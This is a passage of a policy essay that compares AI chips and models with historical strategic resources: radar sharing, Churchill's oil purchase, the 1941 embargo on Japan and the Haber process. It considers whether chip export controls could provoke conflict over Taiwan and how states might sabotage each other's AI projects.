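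Complementary strengths are much harder to find in AI. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Europe hosts 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Tizard went to Washington because America could build what Britain couldn't, and American AI companies have no similar reason to turn to Europe. The exception is chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Taiwan and the Netherlands have something America lacks, but they already sell it to American companies and could use it as leverage only by threatening to stop. Negele and colleagues judge that Europe's main sources of leverage give it limited influence.

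Allies can also help with testing. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, Stanley-Lockman (2021) listed agreements under which the Pentagon and the armed forces of 11 countries, including Britain, France and Germany, could exchange staff and pay to use each other's test facilities. She argued that an AI system that performs predictably in an ally's unfamiliar test environment is likely to be more reliable. This help is useful to the leading country, but it is a small contribution compared with a million magnetrons.

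Allies mostly don't need factories to benefit from shared AI, because a developer can run a model on its own computers and let them use it over the internet. This makes sharing easier, but it also makes it easier to reverse. Britain could not take back the magnetron once Bell Laboratories had the device and its drawings. An ally using Mythos depends on continued access, and in June Washington showed how quickly it could withdraw such access.

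Handing over the model itself would be closer to what Tizard did, and more dangerous. The trained parameters of a large model fit on a few hard drives, and a stolen copy works as well as the original for anyone with enough chips. A captured magnetron was less useful. Germany recovered one from a British bomber shot down near Rotterdam in February 1943. German engineers quickly copied it, but they still had to manufacture the tubes and build radar sets around them, and the Allies stayed ahead.

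Secrecy about the magnetron may not have protected much. A Telefunken report of 1943 shows that German engineers knew the principle from the Leningrad work, which led Bernard Lovell, a British radar pioneer, to ask whether the secrecy had been necessary. But Redhead says that the captured magnetron astonished the Germans. Both could be right if the Germans knew the idea but not how powerful a tube it could produce. AI developers everywhere already know that large models are worth building, so a leader gains little by hiding that idea. The parameters and training details are more worth guarding.

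Some of those details would be hard to share even with a willing ally. In 1943 Stever visited a British factory that had a much better yield of crystal rectifiers, a radar component, than the Americans did. He compared every step with the American process and found no difference, until he noticed that the women packing the rectifiers gently tapped each one on the table. People carry knowledge like that with them, so an ally that wanted to learn to train frontier models would need to exchange researchers as well as files.

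America's position in AI is therefore closer to its position on the atomic bomb in 1946 than to Britain's in 1940. It has the technology and most of the computing capacity, and it doesn't need its allies to produce the models. It may still want to keep them from turning to other suppliers. Britain spent years building its own bomb because America had cut it off, but a European agency that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese open-weight one the same day.

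A country that leads in AI can share it earlier than Britain could safely have shared radar, because it can withdraw access if sharing proves to be a mistake. But this also makes the access less valuable, since a hospital network or a cybersecurity agency can't rely on a tool that a foreign government may switch off without warning. Washington could partly fix this with little sacrifice by giving allied security agencies access on the same day as American companies and promising them notice before any suspension.

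## Oil as a comparison for AI chips and data

Before the First World War, Britain chose to fuel its navy with oil, which it hardly produced, and so came to depend on foreign suppliers. A European agency that relies on an American AI model has the same problem. People compare oil with both the data that developers use to train AI models and the chips that do the training. The comparison with data is older and mostly wrong. Chips are a better match, but a buyer who is cut off can keep using the chips it already has, while oil is used up and has to be replaced.

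### How the Royal Navy came to need oil

Oil holds more energy than the same weight of coal and flows through pipes, so a ship that burns it can go faster, refuel more easily and do without most of its stokers. But Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil, which is why The Spectator Australia's *Going green will roil world politics* (2023) calls the switch a gamble. According to *A Farewell to King Coal* (2018), an article in *The Historical Journal*, Britain, Germany and the United States all switched from coal to oil to gain an advantage at sea, and so created the problem of securing an oil supply.

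In June 1914 Churchill asked the House of Commons for £2.2 million to buy a controlling share in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, the forerunner of BP (Hansard, 1914). By then the navy had built or ordered nearly 250 warships that used oil for some or all of their fuel. Those designed for oil alone could never switch to coal, and neither could submarines.

Churchill worried more about the price of oil in peacetime than about losing the supply in wartime. Standard Oil and Royal Dutch Shell dominated the world's supply, and the navy was paying more than double what it had paid a few years before. Churchill said Shell was always ready to oblige the Admiralty, "at a price". In war, supply would depend on "prices, plus force". He argued that Britain could outbid other customers, and that a navy unable to protect a few tankers would also be unable to protect the country's food.

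The money bought directors with a veto and, for almost fifty years, control of the oil under an area nearly as big as France and Germany combined. Churchill still planned to get less than half of the navy's oil from Persia. He meant to buy the rest elsewhere and keep a reserve that he thought would probably last through a modern war.

Some people feared that the purchase would increase tension with Russia, according to Century Ireland's *British government buys Anglo-Persian Oil Company*. Two weeks after Churchill's speech, an MP complained that one of the most promising wells had since passed into Turkish territory, according to Hansard. The navy's needs may not fully explain the decision. *Petroleum Politics and Persuasion* (Henry, 2021) argues that commercial concerns also played a significant part. Anglo-Persian was short of money, and its head, Charles Greenway, won support by presenting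 the company's interests as the government's.

The war outlasted Britain's oil reserve. In 1917 German submarines sank so many tankers that the navy ran short of oil, and Britain had to appeal to the United States, which supplied most of the Allies' oil. Owning a field in Persia had given Britain some bargaining power over price, but it still needed a friendly supplier and a safe sea route.

### Data as oil

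The phrase "data is the new oil" probably began with the data scientist Clive Humby in 2006 (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*). An article in Foreign Affairs later called the comparison a trope that appeared everywhere from marketing materials to presidential primaries. The investor Kai-Fu Lee argued that if data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". His argument assumes that AI needs data as an engine needs fuel, and that China's huge population and extensive data collection will therefore give it an advantage. On this view, a country should gather as much data as possible and keep it from rivals.

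But burning a barrel of oil uses it up, while a developer can train on the same text many times, and so can a rival with a copy. An embargo on data would do little against a country that had already downloaded it.

Data is also much more task-specific than oil, which can fuel a destroyer or a bus. *Messier than Oil*, from Georgetown University's CSET, quotes Lee and questions whether China's raw data gives it a meaningful military advantage. A summary of the work in *The Geopolitics of Data* gives the example of a self-driving tank on a battlefield full of shell holes, which would learn nothing useful from cars in city traffic. Developers can also generate artificial data, so a large stockpile is less valuable. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, preferred to treat data as "mineral ore", as War on the Rocks reported.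 Someone has to clean, label and organise data before it is useful.

Some data, such as recordings of a rival's submarines, is scarce and hard to replace. But a navy would guard those recordings as it guards other intelligence, and the history of oil offers little guidance on how to do that. Ben Buchanan, who described AI as a triad of data, algorithms and compute, thought data "overvalued and overhyped" as a chokepoint, according to *The LLM Mirage* (2026). He saw more leverage in compute, because governments can control the export of chips.

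### Chips as oil

Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, argue that oil is a better analogy than nuclear weapons for AI and the chips it runs on. As with oil, private companies produce AI and chips, economies depend on them, and governments compete for access to them. Russell and McGravey want the United States to secure its chip supply and support international bodies that would oversee trade in the raw materials.

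*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares only compute with oil and lists four similarities. Compute is valuable enough that OpenAI has spent nearly ten times as much on it as on salaries. A few countries have most of it. Governments can restrict access to it, as the Allies restricted Germany's and Japan's access to oil. It is also scarce, as shown by the price of a flagship Nvidia chip, which tripled in five years after adjusting for inflation.

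American officials use the comparison too. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an alliance to secure the supply chain for AI. Its declaration says that the last century ran on oil and steel, while this one "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it" (quoted in Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains*, 2026). Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea among the members. Taiwan, which makes the most important chips, is only a guest.

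### Whether chips meet the conditions for dependency

Under Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic, an asset is strategic if it has few suppliers and few substitutes, and a rival could cut off the supply. They cite integrated circuits since 1980 as an example, but AI chips meet some of these conditions more fully than others.

The shortage of suppliers is more extreme than it was for oil. IAPS gives these estimates:

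| What the supply chain needs | Main supplier | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, Netherlands | All of them |
| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips | TSMC, Taiwan | About 90% |
| AI chips for sale | Nvidia, United States | 80 to 95% |

A new chip company with a good design would still need fast memory and factory capacity to join it to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's supply of both in 2025. An oil importer can buy from several markets, as Churchill did, but *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, describes layers of AI production with only one or two suppliers. Google and Amazon have reduced their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips, but they still depend on TSMC to make them.

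There are substitutes for Nvidia's AI chips, but they are worse. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. This was partly because of a pause in Nvidia's exports, and Huawei's total output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. Better training methods are another partial substitute. DeepSeek-V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4, from the year before, for about a tenth of the training cost, though some of the saving came from better chips.

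Some people conclude that a chip shortage is good for a country. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued in 2025 that scarcity had made Chinese companies inventive, and that they would be formidable once China could also make advanced chips. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on AI chips. China has since done something similar. Washington relaxed its restrictions in early 2026, but no Nvidia chips had arrived by mid-May, partly because China was favouring its own chipmakers, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Weaponisation of Supply Chains*. This doesn't prove Villasenor right, since China is probably willing to accept worse chips in exchange for a supply that Washington can't cut off. Churchill wanted Britain to have its own oil field for similar reasons, although it kept buying oil from Shell.

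The United States has shown that it can restrict China's supply of AI chips but not stop it. Smugglers get around the controls, and American rules generally let Chinese customers rent compute abroad, as Epoch AI notes. The American supply is vulnerable too, because it depends on Taiwan, which China claims and hasn't ruled out taking by force. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* discusses this danger. A disruption would also hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

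### A flow that burns and a stock that keeps working

Oil is used up as it is burned. A country cut off with six months' supply can make it last a year by halving its consumption, but then its lorries and ships stop unless it has its own wells. A country that can't buy any more AI chips can keep running the ones it has for years, so a cut-off doesn't immediately reduce its compute.

A country cut off from new chips falls behind because its rivals keep buying them. Suppose America has 72 units of compute and China has 10, in line with their shares of the world total, and America's stock grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that the world's quarterly additions have grown at that rate since 2024. The assumption is fairly cautious, since the world's total stock has been growing faster. If China got no new chips, its stock relative to America's after *t* years would be 10 ÷ (72 × 2.5ᵗ).

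A real cut-off would probably be incomplete, so the last two columns assume that China makes or smuggles 5 percent as much new compute as America adds. That is slightly higher than the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's.

| Years after the cut-off | American stock | China with no new chips | Relative to America | China with a 5% leak | Relative to America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 10 | 14% | 10 | 14% |
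| 1 | 180 | 10 | 6% | 15 | 9% |
| 2 | 450 | 10 | 2% | 29 | 6% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 10 | 1% | 63 | 6% |

The table ignores breakdowns, which would make China's position somewhat worse. Without a leak, China's compute falls from a seventh of America's to less than a hundredth in three years, even though it loses no chips. If there is a leak, its compute settles at about 5 percent of America's, whatever it started with, and after three years more than four-fifths of it would come from chips acquired since the cut-off. Those enforcing chip controls should therefore worry more about smuggling and domestic production than about the chips a rival already owns.

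Whether this decline matters depends on what the rival wants to do. It could still train powerful models, and better methods would let it get more from the same chips each year. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that even leading supporters of export controls tend to accept this. They aim to deny China the benefits of using AI throughout its economy, which takes far more chips than training one model. If the danger is a single model that can break into power stations, a chip cut-off may come too late to prevent it. A cut-off would do more to limit how many copies of a model a country can run, and IAPS expects the number of copies to matter more as AI agents take over more human work.

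### Securing a supply that keeps improving

The policy lesson people draw from oil is to secure the supply, hold reserves and protect chokepoints. The US government has tried to secure its supply by getting chip factories built in the United States. It awarded TSMC $6.6 billion for its plant in Arizona, and the company later raised its planned American investment to $165 billion, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*. In August 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, a purchase that resembles Churchill's but came without a board seat.

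Reserves make much less sense for chips than for oil. Oil stored for years burns as well as before, but stored chips lose value as newer ones appear. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, a reserve equal to everything a country bought this year would cover only 40 percent of next year's purchases and 16 percent of the following year's. Using the chips immediately would be better. A reserve of the materials and spare parts that factories need would keep its value longer.

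Protecting the chokepoints is more urgent, because no new factory can quickly replace TSMC's. A blockade of Taiwan would stop most of the growth that keeps America ahead in the table, though America's existing data centres would keep running. If neither country got any new chips, America's lead would stay at about seven to one.

The comparison with oil is weakest on how long a country can keep control of the supply. Oil deposits are fixed in place, and oil from an old field is as good as oil from a new one. Chips are manufactured, so a country without them can learn to make its own, and a country that controls today's best factory may not control the next one. Oil also had substitutes. Churchill offered prizes for making liquid fuel from coal, and Germany later produced it on a large scale, though it was very expensive. A country cut off from chips has more reason to make its own than a country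 cut off from oil had to make substitutes, because the skills it gains will help it build better chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* warns that controls on hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. The controls may still keep China behind for years, since ASML's chipmaking machines are very hard to copy.

Countries that can't make chips have to buy them from foreign companies. Nvidia sells AI equipment to governments, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells them that "every country needs sovereign AI". Yew and colleagues compare this with Aramco, then an American company, which presented its oil business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership in building the nation. They acknowledge that oil companies came to extract a resource, whereas Nvidia comes to sell one. This difference weakens the buyer's position in one respect. When Iran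 nationalised Anglo-Persian's oilfields in 1951, it got the oil that was still in the ground. A government that seized a foreign company's data centre would get chips that were already ageing, and it would have to find someone willing to sell it replacements.

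## The 1941 oil embargo and whether denying chips could provoke war

In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and less than five months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. A country that controls a rival's supply of something vital gains little if the rival goes to war to escape that control. Some historians and investors have therefore asked whether denying advanced chips to China could also lead to war.

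### Tighter controls and larger purchases

Japan needed about 7.3 million kilolitres of oil (46 million barrels) in 1938, and only about 15 percent of it came from Japan, its colonies and Manchuria. The Korean historian 안 (2024) gives these estimates in *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* and cites a calculation that 71 percent of Japan's oil imports came from the United States.

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. Roosevelt wanted to restrain it, but American neutrality laws would have made him cut off arms to China as well, so he began by asking companies to stop sales voluntarily, as the historian Nicholas Mulder explains in ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*. The restrictions then grew step by step:

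| Date | American measure | What Japan could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1938 | A "moral embargo", starting with aircraft | Almost everything else |
| December 1939 | A request to oil companies to withhold the technology for making aviation gasoline | The gasoline itself |
| July 1940 | Restrictions on gasoline of 87 octane or more, and on some steel and scrap iron | Gasoline of 86 octane or less |
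| September 1940 | A ban on all scrap iron | Iron ore and most oil |
| December 1940 to January 1941 | Restrictions on iron ore, steel, copper and other metals | Most oil |

The 87-octane limit protected the 100-octane fuel that American military aircraft used, without hitting Japan too hard. Japan bought ordinary gasoline instead, about five times as much as in 1939. American officials found that it was also importing high-octane fuel mixed with ordinary fuel and separating the two at home. An official complained in a State Department memorandum that Japan could buy lubricating oil good enough for aircraft without a licence. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, compares these arguments over gasoline grades with later ones over which chips Huawei may buy. Nvidia similarly designed its H20 chip to fall just within an export limit.

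Partial controls also encouraged Japan to stock up. In the 11 weeks to the end of May 1941, it took about 4.65 million barrels of American oil, more than in the previous eight and a half months.

### How a quota became an embargo

On 2 July 1941 Japan's leaders decided to take bases in southern French Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oil of the Dutch East Indies. They resolved to go ahead even at the risk of war with Britain and America. Troops moved in later that month.

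Roosevelt met the Japanese ambassador, Nomura Kichisaburō, on 24 July. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* (Welles, 1941) records Roosevelt as saying that he had let oil flow to Japan for two years because stopping it would have given Japan a reason to seize the Dutch oil fields. He offered to seek a guarantee of Indochina's neutrality if Japan withdrew. Two days later he froze Japan's assets in the United States.

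A Japanese importer now needed two permits, an export licence for the oil and a Treasury licence to release the dollars to pay for it. A committee under Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, controlled the money. Roosevelt told his cabinet that he wanted to put a noose around Japan's neck and jerk it now and then, not strangle the country immediately.

On 31 July, Welles proposed letting Japan keep buying lower grades of oil, up to the amounts it had bought in 1935–36, and Roosevelt approved (*The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*). The State Department cancelled Japan's existing oil licences on 1 August and had issued new ones by 11 August (Welles, 1941, *The Acting Secretary of State to Collectors of Customs*, and a footnote to it). The Treasury Department (1941) wrote a procedure allowing licensed oil exports to go ahead.

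By 16 August, officials had approved $180,000 of the $2.1 million in oil exports requested, but none of that oil reached Japan because Acheson's committee wouldn't release the money to pay for it. Britain and the Dutch government in exile had also frozen Japanese assets, so Japan couldn't turn to the Dutch East Indies instead.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to cut off Japan's oil. Irvine Anderson blamed a bureaucratic tangle, while Jonathan Utley blamed Acheson for acting on his own. Mulder also thinks that Acheson and the Treasury tightened the sanctions on their own initiative while Roosevelt was away meeting Churchill. 안 argues that the cut-off was gradual and had Roosevelt's tacit support. The cabinet had let the committee decide policy day by day, and Acheson reported on 29 July that Welles had told him to leave Japan's applications unanswered for the time being.

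It is hard to believe that officials simply deceived Roosevelt, because they told him in the letter of 31 July that the committee was holding applications "without action". But the letter also set out a quota, which would have been pointless if he had already chosen a total embargo. He probably wanted to keep his options open. When Nomura complained on 28 August that no oil was moving, Roosevelt replied that Japan could have its quota, but he did nothing to make the committee release the oil.

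### The conferences of September to December

American officials had predicted Japan's response fairly well. Two government studies in the spring of 1941 concluded that Japan had stored enough oil for about two years of war, and that if its imports stopped, its only choice would be to take the Dutch East Indies. But officials expected Japan to move against the Dutch or British, not attack America. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* says that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had also made Japan less likely to react promptly. The historian Michael Barnhart says in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today* that the State Department thought Japan was too economically vulnerable ever to risk war with the United States.

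The Japanese navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war and might not win in that time. Morton recounts in *Japan's Decision for War* that Nagano advised leaving the alliance with Germany and coming to terms with America. So the embargo at first pushed one of Japan's most important officers towards compromise. By September, with no settlement in sight, Nagano was arguing that Japan faced ruin whether or not it fought, and that it should fight.

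Japan's leaders met before the emperor on 6 September. Suzuki Teiichi, who ran the Planning Board, warned that the fuel stockpile would "reach bottom by June or July" even with strict controls on civilian use. They agreed to keep negotiating but to be ready for war by the end of October. The prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, had been asking to meet Roosevelt, who wanted the main disputes settled first. The army minister, Tōjō Hideki, refused to withdraw from China. Konoe resigned in October and Tōjō replaced him.

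On 5 November the new government approved two last offers:

- **Proposal A** would withdraw Japanese troops from China after a peace treaty, except for some areas where they would stay for perhaps 25 years.
- **Proposal B** would withdraw troops from southern Indochina at once, in return for oil and an American promise not to interfere in Japan's negotiations with China.

Washington rejected Japan's first proposal. The American army and navy wanted to answer the second with a temporary agreement, to gain time to reinforce the Philippines. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, considered one but dropped it after protests from China and a cable from Churchill. The note he delivered on 26 November did not offer a temporary agreement. By then Japan's carriers were on their way to Hawaii, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded.

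On 30 November Konoe asked why Japan couldn't carry on with "broken economic relations but without war". Tōjō answered that this would lead to gradual impoverishment, and the next day the council voted for war.

### Cause or timing

Japan was preparing to move south well before the freeze. The army had begun training three divisions for the tropics in December 1940, and by the next month Admiral Yamamoto had his staff working on an attack on Pearl Harbor. In *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, Record (2009) concludes that Japanese aggression was the root cause of the war, but that the embargo pushed Japan into attacking while it still could. He thinks war with America was probably inevitable by the end of 1941.

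War between Japan and the United States may not have been "inevitable". Morton points out that Japan could have attacked only the British and Dutch colonies, in which case Roosevelt would have had to persuade a reluctant Congress to declare war. Japan's navy rejected that plan because American forces in the Philippines would have threatened its supply lines. The embargo seems to have determined when the war began and strengthened the case for attacking America, but Japan already had the ambitions that the embargo was meant to restrain.

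### Why the weaker side may attack first

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, and makes a pre-emptive attack because it thinks the other side is about to strike. Japan's war was preventive, since no American attack was imminent and Washington wanted more time. A government can reduce the danger of pre-emption by making its own forces look less ready to attack, but this doesn't help against a rival that fears growing weaker over the next five years.

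In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland explains such wars by what states expect of trade. He argues that dependence on trade makes a state peaceful if it expects the trade to continue and dangerous if it expects to lose access, however much it is buying today. Mulder borrows Christopher Clark's phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for the feeling that time is closing in. He finds it in China too, where some Nationalists wanted to fight Japan in 1937 because they thought Japan would grow stronger each year.

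In 1941, the Japanese navy's tonnage was 70 percent of America's, the ratio its planners had wanted at the Washington Naval Conference. Record reports that the navy expected this to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Most of the expected fall came from new American ships, which Japan would have faced even without the oil embargo.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a country can choose a war that it expects to lose. Suppose Japan's leaders valued victory at 100, defeat at 0 and acceptance of American terms at 10. If they gave themselves a 20 percent chance of winning, war was worth 20 to them and peace only 10. If they thought their chance would fall to 5 percent in a year, they had a reason to attack at once. But if better American terms had raised the value of peace to 30, they would have done better to settle, even with the same navy and dwindling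 oil. Acheson thought that "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking America, but he did not consider how bad the alternative looked from Tokyo.

Oil sanctions had worked a year before. In the summer of 1940 Britain and America briefly held up Spain's supplies to discourage Franco from joining the Axis, and stopping two tankers at Houston was enough. Mulder thinks this success made Washington overconfident about Japan. But Spain was exhausted by civil war and had no oilfields it could seize, and Britain and America were not asking Franco to give up an empire.

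### From oil to chips

An argument that denying chips could provoke China has four steps:

1. Denial makes the target expect to decline.
2. The target sees no concession it could accept that would end the denial.
3. Force could secure the resource or remove the threat.
4. So the target prefers a bad gamble now to a worse position later.

The investor Ray Dalio has likened cutting China off from chips to cutting Japan off from oil. Mulder notes that the countries restricting chips for China include America, Britain and the Netherlands, three of the four that Japanese nationalists said were encircling Japan. The fourth was China, and Japan has now taken its place among the countries imposing restrictions. Mulder adds that the situation isn't the same yet. Barnhart's interviewers made the comparison, but he doesn't make it himself. He advises finding out who makes decisions in Beijing and how.

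China's leaders have less reason to expect decline than Japan's did in 1941. Chips keep working after a cut-off, so China faces no date when its data centres will stop running. It also makes chips of its own, and its best models are only months behind America's.

China's chip purchases suggest that it feels less threatened than Japan did in 1941. Early that year Japan bought all the oil it could. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, while still barring newer ones, but Beijing favoured its own suppliers. A government that feared the controls would cripple its economy would probably have bought the chips and put off building up Huawei. Still, the smuggling and renting of chips show that Chinese companies want more than they can get at home, and Beijing's confidence may not last if Huawei can't expand.

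The denials also differ in scale. Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade in 1941, by Record's estimate. China still trades with most of the world and can retaliate without fighting, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports.

Japan had to choose between its oil and its conquests in China. Washington has made no comparable demand of Beijing. It restricts chips because of what China could do with them, so China has no obvious way to get the rules lifted. That is less humiliating than Hull's terms, but it also leaves Chinese moderates with no concession to offer. The limited sales help because they show that the rules can loosen. If Washington stopped those sales and the renting of chips abroad, then made their return depend on concessions over Taiwan or Communist Party rule, it would come much closer to repeating 1941.

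### Taiwan and the Dutch East Indies

The oil Japan lacked was in weakly defended colonies. The Dutch damaged their oil wells as they retreated, but Japanese engineers soon had many of them working again. Taiwan's chip factories would be much harder to capture in working order. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's factories inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and America. ASML's machines need parts and software that China couldn't get during a war.

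*Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, went further and proposed that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy Taiwan's chip factories if China invaded. This threat would deter a government that wanted Taiwan for its chips, but Beijing claimed the island long before TSMC existed and might accept losing the factories in order to take it.

China could also gain from stopping the factories without capturing them. While America keeps adding chips and China gets few, China falls further behind each year. A blockade of Taiwan that cut off new chips to both countries would keep the gap from growing. The more completely Washington denies China these factories' chips, the less China loses if production stops. Some commentators on Taiwan make a similar point about the "silicon shield", the idea that the island is safer because everyone needs its chips.

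That argument is more worrying than the one about an invasion to seize the plants, but it leaves out most of China's economy. Chinese factories use huge numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan in phones, cars and other goods, and a war would also put China's seaborne trade at risk. For a shortage of AI chips to justify those risks, China's leaders would have to believe that AI would soon determine which country dominated the other.

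They would also have to discount the risk of nuclear war. The calculation above valued defeat at 0. If defeat might include nuclear war and leaders therefore value defeat at minus 1,000, a 20 percent chance of winning 100 makes the gamble worth minus 780. No plausible loss of chips would be as bad. Nuclear deterrence is weaker against a blockade or a quarantine by coastguard ships, because China could begin with steps too small to justify a nuclear reply and hope to stop before nuclear war, much as Tōjō's government hoped for a limited war.

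The chip controls of late 2026 don't seem likely to cause a war by themselves. If China had already decided to take Taiwan by force, they might affect when it attacked, much as the embargo affected when Japan moved south.

### Attacking a rival that is about to win

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argue that a state close to superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage its AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a name borrowed from nuclear deterrence. Rivals would begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this deterrence already exists, and recommend making it more stable,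 for example by building data centres far from cities.

The trigger in 1941 was Japan's own loss of oil, whereas here it would be a rival's success in developing AI. A country with all the chips it wanted might therefore still attack, and a country with hardly any might do nothing while its rival was far from succeeding. Like Japan's attack, this one would be preventive, unless the rival was about to use its new system to strike. But sabotage could be limited to a few buildings, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, whereas Japan needed to hold oilfields for years.

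The proposal assumes that each side can tell when the other is close. Japan could forecast American tonnage three years ahead from published shipbuilding plans. A false alarm is more likely with unreleased models, and it could lead to an attack on an ordinary training run. Sabotage might also delay the work by only a few months if it continued elsewhere. The threat of sabotage deters only leaders who would rather give up the lead than risk losing some data centres. In 1941, American leaders relied on a fleet in Hawaii and bombers in the Philippines to deter Japan, but the Japanese treated both as targets.

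Chip denial could make this sort of deterrence less stable. A country that can't win the race has more reason to stop the leader, and with about a seventh of America's compute, China would have far fewer data centres to lose if the two countries sabotaged each other. But keeping China well behind makes an American attack on Chinese projects less likely.

### Signs that the danger is growing

Xi Jinping said in 2021 that time and momentum were on China's side. If Chinese leaders came to believe the opposite, that would matter more than further angry statements about export controls. The change might appear in their purchases before their speeches. A sudden order to buy every permitted foreign chip, after years of favouring Huawei, would suggest that Beijing no longer expected to catch up or expected to lose access soon. If Huawei's production stagnated while American data centres kept growing,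 Beijing would have reason to doubt that it could catch up.

Wider sanctions would be another warning sign, particularly if they reached fuel, food or payments, because they would then threaten China's whole economy. A deadline for negotiations would also be a warning sign if it came with military preparations that are expensive to maintain, such as gathering civilian ships and stocks of blood near the Taiwan Strait. Japan set its deadline in September 1941 partly because its oil was running down and the weather would soon be worse for landings.

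Signs of a move toward sabotage would include attacks on the power or cooling of large data centres, and official claims that one country was months from superintelligence. Such claims could be dangerous even if wrong.

Good intelligence may not be enough to interpret this. In 1941 the Americans were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew that Proposal B was its last offer. They warned their commanders in the Pacific to expect war within days, and named the Philippines, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as likely targets.

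## The Haber process and the control of dual-use chemistry

Germany lost its supply of nitrate in 1914, when the British navy cut it off from Chile. Japan seized oilfields when it lost its oil, but Germany made a substitute using nitrogen from the air. Nitrate was the raw material for both fertiliser and explosives, so the Haber process that replaced it was dual-use. Its history helps to show whether denying a rival something it needs pushes the rival into making its own. That history also led, much later, to a treaty that allows civilian use of chemicals but bans their use as weapons.

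### Ammonia from air

Air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, but most plants can't use it until something has combined it with another element. The Haber process combines it with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

High pressure favours ammonia, because four volumes of gas become two. Low temperature favours it too, because the reaction gives off heat, but a cold mixture reacts far too slowly. Heating it speeds up the reaction but also breaks the ammonia apart again. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort* (Travis, 2015) describes the compromise that Fritz Haber and his English assistant, Robert Le Rossignol, found at Karlsruhe. They used about 200 atmospheres, high heat and a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. Each pass turned only a few percent of the gas into ammonia, so they removed the ammonia and sent the remaining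 gas through again.

In July 1909 Haber demonstrated his apparatus to BASF, a German dye maker. By one account, a bolt sprang under the pressure, and Carl Bosch, the company's nitrogen specialist, left before the repair. His colleague Alwin Mittasch stayed and saw liquid ammonia appear the next day. Haber's best catalyst was osmium, and BASF bought about 100 grams, probably most of the world's supply. Mittasch's team then ran over 2,000 tests and found a cheap replacement in iron with small additives. Bosch worked out that hydrogen was making the steel reactors brittle, so he gave them a soft-iron lining and an outer shell with holes to let the hydrogen escape. The first plant opened at Oppau on 9 September 1913 and made 20 tons of ammonia a day for fertiliser.

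Making explosives takes more steps. Chemists react the ammonia with air over another catalyst, dissolve the resulting gas in water to make nitric acid, and use the acid to make compounds such as TNT.

Estimates of how many people the process feeds today are very rough. Turino, writing for the Environment and Society Portal, says that nitrogen fertiliser helps grow half of the world's food, enough for about 4 billion people. AgWeb's *Fertilizer Wars* also credits Haber with feeding 4 billion. But 4 billion people would not necessarily starve without the process, since farmers could use more manure and people could eat less meat.

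### How long the replacement took

The Haber process was a tiny part of Germany's nitrogen supply before the war, according to German newspaper figures that Travis quotes:

| Source, 1913 | Tons of nitrogen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chilean nitrate | 116,000 | 52% |
| Ammonia from gasworks | 92,000 | 41% |
| Cyanamide | 6,000 | 3% |
| Norwegian nitrate | 4,500 | 2% |
| Haber process | 4,000 | 2% |

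Cyanamide is a solid that factories made by heating calcium carbide in nitrogen. Steam turns it into ammonia.

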